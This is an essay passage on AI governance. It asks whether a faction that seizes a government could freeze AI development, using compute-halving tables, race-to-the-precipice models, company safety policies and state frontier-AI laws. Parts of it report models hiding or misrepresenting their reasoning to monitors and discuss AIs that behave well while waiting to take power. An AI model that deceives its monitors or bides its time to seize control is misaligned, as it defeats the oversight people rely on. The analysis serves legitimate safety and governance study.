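Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for H, the time it takes for the computing power needed to reach a given capability to halve. They put H at about 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14. At that rate, a project with 10 per cent of the computing power needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to reach the same capability, and a project with 1 per cent needs 6.6 halvings, or almost four and a half years.

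The 8-month estimate comes from models built before AI did much of the research, so progress may now be faster. In late 2025, OpenAI said the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. At that rate, the cost would halve every 2.3 months. Cheaper hardware may account for part of the fall, since the figure measures cost rather than training computation. The figure is therefore better treated as an extreme case than as a replacement for the 8 months. The last two rows of the table illustrate slower progress.

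| Halving time (H) | Catch-up with 10% of the computing power | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 months (late-2025 cost figure) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 months (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 8 months (2024 estimate) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 14 months (slow end) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |
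| 80 months | 22 years | 44 years | 66 years |

These are the times needed to match the frozen AI, and building a successor would take longer. If the successor needs ten times as much computing power as the frozen AI did, a project with 1 per cent would need the time shown in the last column.

As methods improve, the regime would have to keep lowering its legal limit on compute. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 32,000 chips three months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, the equivalent limit after ten years is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single chip could do in three months, so the police would have to license individual chips. If it halves every 24 months, reaching that capability in three months would still take 1,000 chips after ten years, and these would be much harder to hide than one.

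By this formula, finding and destroying nine tenths of the hidden chips extends the freeze by 3.3 halving times, a one-time gain. Making research ten times slower makes the whole freeze last ten times as long. So confiscating hardware can add some years, but the regime also has to suppress research for the freeze to last decades.

A freeze would slow research even without a ban on research. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause leaves fewer people working on AI capabilities and less computing power for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it on a large model, and a secret project can't try many. Suppose the freeze cuts research effort to a hundredth of its former level, and the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort. Progress falls to a tenth of its old pace, H rises from 8 months to 80, and a project with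 1 per cent of the computing power takes 44 years to catch up. The square root is an assumption, but the example shows that a successful ban on research might lengthen the catch-up time from years to decades.

AIs that can do research could undo much of this. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Anyone who steals a copy of the faction's AI can use it to do research without meetings, publications or salaries. They would still need chips to run it and to test its ideas.

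### Policing research

Algorithmic research needs much less conspicuous equipment than a large training run, so a government that wanted to be sure nobody was doing it would have to know what a great many people were reading, discussing and trying out on their computers. Carlsmith finds this surveillance "extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and potentially for a good deal longer. But he thinks the difficulty of restricting algorithms is a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.

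Only part of this limit applies to a regime that doesn't care about liberty. It won't reject surveillance on principle, and it probably wants most of the equipment anyway to look for plotters. If a country has 100,000 people with the skills to improve AI, watching each of them around the clock would cost about $8.8 billion a year at the 2022 computing price used earlier, which many states could afford. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic even about enforcement by ordinary domestic governments, which already restrict some research on dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons. A police state should find enforcement easier than they do.

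The regime has to be able to recognise forbidden research. An improvement in AI may begin as a statistical method for weather forecasting or a way to make government software run faster. If the censors ban everything that might help AI, they damage work the regime needs. Researchers will get around a ban on work that mentions AI by calling it something else. Ordinary police can't tell which research is forbidden, so the regime needs inspectors who understand the frontier of the field, and these are the people best able to start a secret AI project.

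Fear can also keep officials from telling a ruler what he needs to know. An official who discovers that a laboratory in his district has broken the limit might report it if he expects a reward, but he has good reason to keep quiet if he expects to be shot for letting it happen. Aligned AI inspectors wouldn't have this particular motive.

A ruthless regime could probably enforce a freeze at home for more than a few years. I wouldn't put much weight on any estimate beyond that, because no government has tried to suppress a field that so many people already know how to practise.

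### The regime's own engineers and AI systems

A ruler who eventually wants to launch a successor will find a freeze harder to enforce than one who never does, because he needs engineers to study alignment while he waits. Carlsmith wants any pause to leave room for this research on real AI systems, because learning how to make AI safe is the main reason to pause. But those engineers need chips, access to the best models and permission to experiment, and some of what they learn will help them build stronger AI. A ruler who plans to launch in eighteen years therefore has to keep their laboratories open and watch them closely, whereas he could close them if he wanted a permanent freeze.

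The regime also has to keep its own AI from doing the forbidden work. Millions of copies might be writing software, and some could improve AI training methods even if nobody had asked for a successor. Engineers could train the AI to refuse such tasks and have other copies look for violations. This requires aligning only the near-human-level AI, whose work people can still check, but copies that share a flaw could all miss the same violations.

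Nobody can easily enforce the limit against the ruler himself. In the domestic system that Carlsmith favours, a regulator that builds no AI decides whether a company may proceed, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without making any. A dictator can create such an agency, but he can also dismiss its director if he changes his mind. If the five rulers in the opening case had their AI enforce a three-vote rule, the rule could cover training runs too, but any three of them could still approve one.

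A freeze has to survive every change of mind and every succession. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. For an even chance of lasting fifty years, it would need a yearly risk of failure of about 1.4 per cent. These figures assume a constant risk, which is optimistic because improving methods make secret projects easier over time.

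### Foreign projects

A national regime can enforce a freeze at home and still fail because a foreign laboratory builds the successor AI. Carlsmith thinks one country might be able to confirm that another isn't building new data centres, but that ruling out a secret, state-backed project to improve algorithms would be much harder. The regime's willingness to restrict liberty doesn't help it stop foreign projects, because its police have no power abroad.

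The faction may still be able to agree on a freeze with its rivals. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well be more than victory is worth. Each side therefore wants to wait as long as it believes the other will. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

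Carlsmith warns that the reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger or cares too much about winning. An old ruler who would accept a 32 per cent risk for himself might race even against a rival who had stopped. A new dictator can sign a treaty without asking a legislature, but foreign governments have just seen him break his own country's constitution and may not trust him to keep the treaty.

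A treaty that lets AI development continue in safe steps is even harder to enforce, because someone has to check each step. Carlsmith notes that international inspectors would need to see a country's most secret methods, and that the country would expect those methods to leak to its rivals, whose secret projects could then advance faster. A treaty that stops everyone's development avoids this problem, as does a freeze that one country imposes on the rest, since that country needn't consult them about its own projects.

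*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains the closest published description of such an imposed arrangement. In its "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it has to stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware or software limits, avoid building misaligned AI, and turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage. It also has to avoid "authoritarian power grabs". MIRI rates the scenario's risks of loss of control, war and harmful lock-in as high, and only its risk of misuse as low.

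A faction that has seized the United States has already failed the last test on MIRI's list and still has to pass the others. The main difficulty is again that it would need the successor to control foreign AI, and so would take the risk that a freeze is supposed to prevent. The faction could avoid this only if near-human-level AI, its army, and its influence over the chip supply were together enough to make other major powers stop advancing their AI, which seems unlikely if a rival has nuclear weapons.

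MIRI also describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to damage each other's projects. A faction could join such a standoff without conquering anyone. MIRI worries that the standoff would be stable only while countries can see and disrupt each other's projects. Countries can probably do both while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but better algorithms could change that. MIRI prefers a coordinated international halt, which it thinks might have to last for decades. It rates the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low under a halt, but admits that a halt would be difficult to implement.

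### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The United States faced a similar choice after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when American officials had to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. That October, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort. Most of its members thought the country should never build the weapon, and that its atomic bombs would be an adequate answer even if the Soviets built one. Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the weapon.

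President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. He had no proof that the Soviets were close to a hydrogen bomb. According to one account of the final meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice. The United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955.

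Scholars disagree about whether American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have worked. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could safely have waited, because it would have had time to catch up if the Soviets had gone first. But Soviet physicists were already working on the bomb before Truman decided to pursue it. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, a one-sided freeze would have delayed only the Americans, though York might still be right that the delay would have been safe.

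Violations of the proposed ban on the hydrogen bomb would have been much easier to detect than violations of a freeze on AI. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could detect a test, and nobody could rely on such a weapon without testing one. But a government can train and test a stronger AI in a building that looks like any other data centre. The advisers could also rely on a stock of atomic bombs that would remain deadly whatever the Soviets built, while a regime's near-human-level AI might offer little protection against a more capable foreign AI.

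A ruler who fears being overthrown by a more capable AI has a reason for restraint that Truman lacked when he decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. But Truman's belief that a rival could build the bomb was enough to persuade him, and the generals of a regime that controls only one country would make the same argument about AI every year.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns looks at first like a case of a dominant regime successfully restraining a weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family took control of the country in the early seventeenth century, licensed gunmaking and later cut most contact with foreigners. The American writer Noel Perrin argued in 1979 that Japan had then largely given up the gun and gone back to the sword. In his view, this proved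 that a society could turn away from an advanced weapon.

Historians of Japan have disputed most of this. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries throughout the period. The historian David Howell has shown that peasants also owned many guns, which they used to drive wild animals from their crops, and that the authorities treated these largely as farm tools. The government registered and restricted firearms but doesn't seem to have tried to eliminate them.

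The case is still useful, because Japanese guns improved very little. When the American fleet arrived in 1853, many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned long before. The country had been at peace for more than two centuries, so nobody had much reason to pay for better weapons. It is hard to say how much the licences also slowed improvement.

A global regime might hope for the same kind of peace, with no foreign fleet to fear and no rivals to give its army much use for stronger AI. But better AI, unlike better guns, would be useful in peacetime because it could make people richer or cure their diseases. Engineers, officials, sick people and an ageing ruler would all have reasons to want a more capable successor. The shoguns could leave guns in the villages for two centuries because no peasant was going to improve them. A regime that left chips in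 private hands could not assume that nobody would improve the AI, particularly if the owners also had copies of an AI that could do research.

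## How safety effort changes when the race ends

Each month of extra testing delays any developer, but one with a rival close behind also risks losing first place. This is the main reason to expect a victorious faction to take more care over its successor AI than competing companies would, and it was the first reason Finnveden gave for thinking that a coup lowers the risk of AI takeover. The best-known model of AI races supports this reasoning, though partly because the model omits the downsides of safety work for a developer with no rivals.

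### The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking fewer precautions raises the score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

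A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

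s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

If enmity (e) is 0.5 and the leader has a narrow lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. With a wide lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. Raising e to 1 increases the chance of disaster to 90 per cent with the narrow lead and 60 per cent with the wide one.

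Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, each chooses s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Surprisingly, this is never more dangerous than when they know more. The next table gives the average chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with µ set to 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
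|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As an exception to the rule about extra teams, adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

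The result about information depends on each team choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their model is closer to the situation of two governments that have agreed on a freeze.

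A national seizure changes several of these quantities at once. Suppose a country has four of the world's five leading developers and a faction merges them into one that is no more capable than a typical team, leaving two developers in the race. If enmity is 0.5 and each team knows the others' capabilities, the average risk falls from 67 to 42 per cent. But a foreign government may fear a dictator's victory much more than it feared a company's. If enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 67 per cent. The merger would help more if pooling the four developers' chips gave the regime a wide lead.

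### What companies have done under competition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Two leading companies account for this problem in their safety policies.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks from its models. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI's announcement of its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the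 Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company won't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it has made "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow those measures when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them.

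OpenAI's clause allows it to do less on safety if a rival does less, while Anthropic's commits it to do more if its rivals do more. Each company's safety effort therefore depends on what its competitors do, as the race model predicts.

This is evidence about promises, which may differ from the effort companies make. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections and promised to match a competitor's more effective ones if the cost was similar. Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation of having to pause while others pressed on, a situation it wrote had not yet arisen. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless.

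A company that simply wanted to go faster would also blame its competitors, so statements blaming them can't show how careful the company would be without competition. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing the frontier so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several other developers soon voiced support. Six companies signed a White House accord that month, but it sets no limit on speed.

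Competition can also make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer selling AI access to firms that bear the losses when the AI misbehaves. These firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a repeated race, customers may discover that a team has skipped precautions and stop using its products. A regime that owns the only developer and whose ministries have to use its AI would face neither pressure.

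### What safety costs a developer without rivals

If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model had only one team, the team's payoff would be s, so it would choose complete safety and there would be no disaster. The only downside of safety in the model is that a team may fall behind in the race, so a lone developer is careful by assumption.

A real regime still has to make sacrifices for safety. Testing delays whatever the ruler wants from the successor AI, and he may die waiting. The police and the ministries can't use chips and engineers assigned to safety research. The regime may also have to give up some of the successor's capability, for instance by making it wait for human approval before it acts or by confining it to methods engineers can follow.

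To add such costs to the model, suppose complete safety would use up a fraction k of the value of success, and partial safety proportionally less. The lone team's payoff is then s × (1 − k × s). It still chooses complete safety if k is at most a half. If k is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of about 0.63 and accepts a 37 per cent chance of disaster, even though it has no rivals.

Some later models include a direct cost of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company that plays safe pays a fee and advances one step a round, while a company that plays unsafe advances one and a half steps but may lose all its winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a race of this type. Two companies that always play safe earn 59 each. If both always play unsafe, each earns 68 multiplied by its chance of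 avoiding a setback. If these are the only two strategies, competing companies have no safe equilibrium unless the risk of a setback is at least 51 per cent. A single owner of both companies would play safe once the risk exceeded 13 per cent, because 68 × (1 − risk) would then be less than 59. Ending this race therefore greatly lowers the risk that the players will accept, but not to zero.

Fudenberg and Koh's model includes forgone profit. Safety improves at a fixed speed, and both firms earn more as their AI gets better. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the firms hold back even though they are still rivals, because a disaster would end both their profits. In between, either outcome is possible. The model also covers what the firms would prefer if they could decide together. Suppose racing raises their profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances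 half as fast as capability can. Moving at the speed of safety then gives up 5 percentage points of growth a year, so both firms would rather race if the effective risk of disaster were below 5 per cent a year.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the race when delay also has drawbacks. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three competing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. A global regime that owns every laboratory could set such a rule.

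In the model, a laboratory delays another month only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by at least a threshold amount. For competing laboratories, the threshold is 0.083. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 0.075 of this, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The last 0.0025 is ordinary impatience, which would remain if one owner controlled everything. A ruler with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year has an extra reason to hurry, so his threshold would be about 0.007. The risk in the model is 12 per cent at a threshold of 0.0075, so his would be slightly lower.

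This is the strongest quantitative support for expecting a careful victor, but the numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent is again AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race as fast as he had assumed. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. The slow pace also requires laboratories to devote only 0.06 per cent of their computing power to capability research, far less than they have ever tried. The model also leaves out the value of the services AI provides in the meantime.

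Gan's paper on risk ceilings does count those services. In one of its policies, a developer puts all its computing power into safety research at first, and then all that it can spare from development. The risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent. The developer loses 13 per cent of the value of its services over five years, but all of their value over the first two. A company might recover from that. A faction uses those services to watch its opponents and run its ministries, and it would lose them in the years when it is most likely to fall. If safety research turns out to be more productive, the policy with the smallest loss gives up only 4.1 per cent over five years, but it still begins with 7.5 months of nothing but safety research. A faction would have to keep part of its computing power for governing and accept slower progress on safety.

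A lone developer can also misjudge the risk, a possibility the race model leaves out by assuming that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is. Ending the race helps by leaving fewer developers who could make this mistake. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them launches it, compared with 10 per cent for a single developer of the same quality. But a leader who thought a coup was a good bet may be more likely to underestimate risk. If his own chance of making the mistake is above 41 per cent, the world was safer with the five companies. He also has no competitors whose accidents he could learn from.

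### When a ruler with a rival should wait

Carlsmith's two-country example also shows what changes when the rival is gone. In it, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if the ruler's country builds first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if neither rushes. What changes depends on how the ruler values the outcomes. Suppose a world he controls is worth 1 to him, a world his rival controls is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. If neither rushes and extinction is avoided, suppose the resulting world is worth the average of 1 and v. The table gives his expected payoffs, assuming he builds first if he rushes.

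| | Rival rushes | Rival waits | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler rushes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruler waits | 0.4 × v | 0.45 × (1 + v) | 0.9 |

If the rival rushes, the ruler should rush too, even if he does not care who wins. Without a rival, he should wait, as long as he has at least a 56 per cent chance of surviving until the safer launch. So if he was rushing because of the rival, ending the race removes his reason to rush, provided he uses the extra time to lower the risk.

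If a rival exists but is waiting, he should wait too unless v is below 0.11. Most heads of government would probably put v well above that, since life under a foreign power's AI is much better than extinction, but a dictator who expects the victors to execute him might not.

Carlsmith adds that holding back can be best even when the other side rushes, because a second project may add its own risk of extinction. Suppose that either project's failure would kill everyone and that the failures are independent. If both countries build, humanity survives 20 per cent of the time. If each side is equally likely to end up in control, the ruler does better by staying out whenever v is above a third.

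### Burning a lead

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down without an agreement. It uses its lead to do safety work, then speeds up again before anyone overtakes it, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The slowdown can last only as long as the lead allows, and that may not be long if everyone is racing, including those who want a lead so they can burn it.

A leader that pauses may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign project that is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that pauses. The project initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's methods, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. But a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. At the model's ordinary rate of safety research, a year's pause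 would lower the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent, while a 4.4-month pause would lower it only to about 62 per cent.

The foreign project also adds risk. In the scenario with the six-month lead, the total chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader develops at the safest steady pace that keeps it in front, the chance is still 57 per cent, and more than half of that risk comes from the follower's AI. A full 12-month pause lowers the total to 29 per cent.

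The 29 per cent figure assumes that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country's project, perhaps by intervening to stop it. For a two-year pause by both countries, Gan estimates the risk at 7 per cent with this assumption and 79 per cent without it. So a national regime gains a lot from using its lead for safety work only if the lead is long and its successor AI can then stop foreign projects. If a rival is close behind and equally well equipped, the lead is only a few months, and a coup that disrupts the regime's own laboratories could easily use that up.

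*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warns the United States against provoking a race. A faction that used AI to seize the American government would be a considerable provocation to China.

A new regime could try to lengthen its lead by keeping its methods secret. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15 and lowers the total risk from 29 to 18 per cent. A police state can isolate its laboratories more thoroughly than a company can, but engineers who flee the country after the coup will take what they know to the foreign project.

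## Which safety checks a seizure removes

Competitors and other outsiders catch developers' mistakes, but the argument for a careful victor is mainly about how competitors make developers hurry. A rival company has the equipment to find a flaw in another's safety test and a good reason to publish it, and an engineer who thinks a system is dangerous can resign and tell a reporter. If such people do much to keep developers careful, a faction that silences them will have more time to build its successor but fewer people to warn it of a mistake. How much it loses depends partly on how well these checks work now.

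### Rivals, outside testers and customers

Competitors know what problems to look for in each other's work. For example, few people outside a leading laboratory could have written Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's perplexity proposal. But companies can't easily criticise systems they haven't seen, and they have little reason to object to risky practices they also follow.

A faction that merges its country's laboratories ends this kind of criticism at home. Foreign laboratories survive a national seizure, but a foreign government that finds a weakness in a dictator's AI would probably rather exploit it than tell him. If the regime is global, no rival laboratories are left to look for weaknesses in its AI.

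Outside testers such as METR and Epoch AI have less reason than a company's staff to please its executives, but they need the company's permission to test anything it hasn't released. After a seizure, a domestic tester would also need the regime's permission to publish. The regime might well refuse, because people who read that its AI is unreliable would also learn that the surveillance it runs with that AI is unreliable.

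A regime whose ministries have no other AI supplier loses the safety check that comes from customers being able to leave. Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that markets supply safety well when buyers suffer the harm quickly and can see where it came from. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. After Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use racial slurs in 2016, the embarrassment gave other AI companies a reason to develop ways of preventing such behaviour. Markets do much worse when harm takes years to appear or falls on third parties, and Nielsen expects many of the harms from superintelligence to be of this kind. The check therefore works well for everyday faults, such as an AI that insults customers, but poorly for the fault the regime should fear most, because customers can't detect an AI that behaves well while it waits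 for a chance to take power.

Companies may give up some of these checks without any seizure. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Such a model would have no outside customers, and rivals and testers would see it only by invitation. The remaining checks would be the law and the company's own staff.

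### Regulators and courts

Three American states have passed laws specifically about the most advanced AI. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties under California's SB 53. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

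However, the company writes the framework itself and may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. It has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the section sets no minimum. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the law's approach "very light-touch". Legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. People who suffer harm can't sue under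 the Act. The office that will receive the reports is very new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits, which will be annual from 2028. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor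 checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, which is easier than checking whether its AI is safe. The public sees a redacted report.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Illinois only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

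These laws are weak, but they make lying risky and create records that a court could use. A faction would remove most of that protection, and the wording of the laws would help it do so. The Illinois bill defines a developer as a "person" and lists only nongovernmental persons, so a laboratory seized by the state would probably fall outside it. New York and Illinois also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A head of government who ignores the courts could act without these exemptions, but they would let him silence state regulators while appearing to obey the law.

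### Staff and reporters

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid or misrepresented their reasoning to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

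OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Readers can't tell from Mills's article whether staff pressure caused any of this, or how many colleagues disagree with her anonymous sources. Still, the public learned about a dispute that neither company had a commercial reason to publicize.

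Staff can also leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now a competitor, in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. California protects AI whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and Illinois will too. But the Illinois protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming may have to rely on other laws.

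Employees' ability to talk to the press is probably the check that would disappear soonest after a seizure. Two dozen people can talk to a reporter today because their employers can't watch everyone constantly, but a regime with millions of AI workers could assign one to watch each engineer. It could also forbid engineers to resign or emigrate. Some would escape and talk to the foreign press, but their information would become more outdated every month. Others would stay and keep quiet, which would create a different problem for the ruler.

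### Why bad news may not reach the ruler

A ruler can replace outside critics with his own inspectors only if the inspectors tell him the truth. Suppose the successor has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the ruler's engineers would discover the danger 80 per cent of the time. Their warning then has to pass through five people, such as a laboratory director and a minister, each of whom might be punished for the failure it describes. The table shows how much the ruler can infer if no warning arrives, assuming nobody raises a false alarm.

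| Chance that each person passes the warning on | Chance that a warning reaches the ruler once engineers find the danger | Risk that remains if he hears nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 18% |
| 60% | 8% | 29% |

In the last row, his officials' silence should barely change his estimate of the risk, which falls from 30 per cent to 29 per cent. But he may not know how frightened they are. If he mistakes them for the franker officials in the second row, he will estimate the risk at 18 per cent, and he will go ahead if he has decided to accept a risk of 20 per cent or less.

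He may also have appointed people who find fewer problems. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a capable adviser is dangerous to a dictator because the adviser is better at judging which plots are likely to succeed, so weak dictators tend to choose mediocre but loyal subordinates. If loyal engineers find the danger only 40 per cent of the time, the risk that remains when he hears no warning is about 25 per cent, even with the officials in the second row.

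Dictators have made exceptions for weapons they badly wanted. Stalin employed first-rate physicists to build his atomic bomb, and they succeeded. But a bomb test quickly shows whether the physicists were right. An AI system that behaves well only while it waits for a chance to misbehave gives no such signal, so a ruler would find it much harder to tell competent safety engineers from those who say what he wants to hear.

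### Whether honest AI advisers would help

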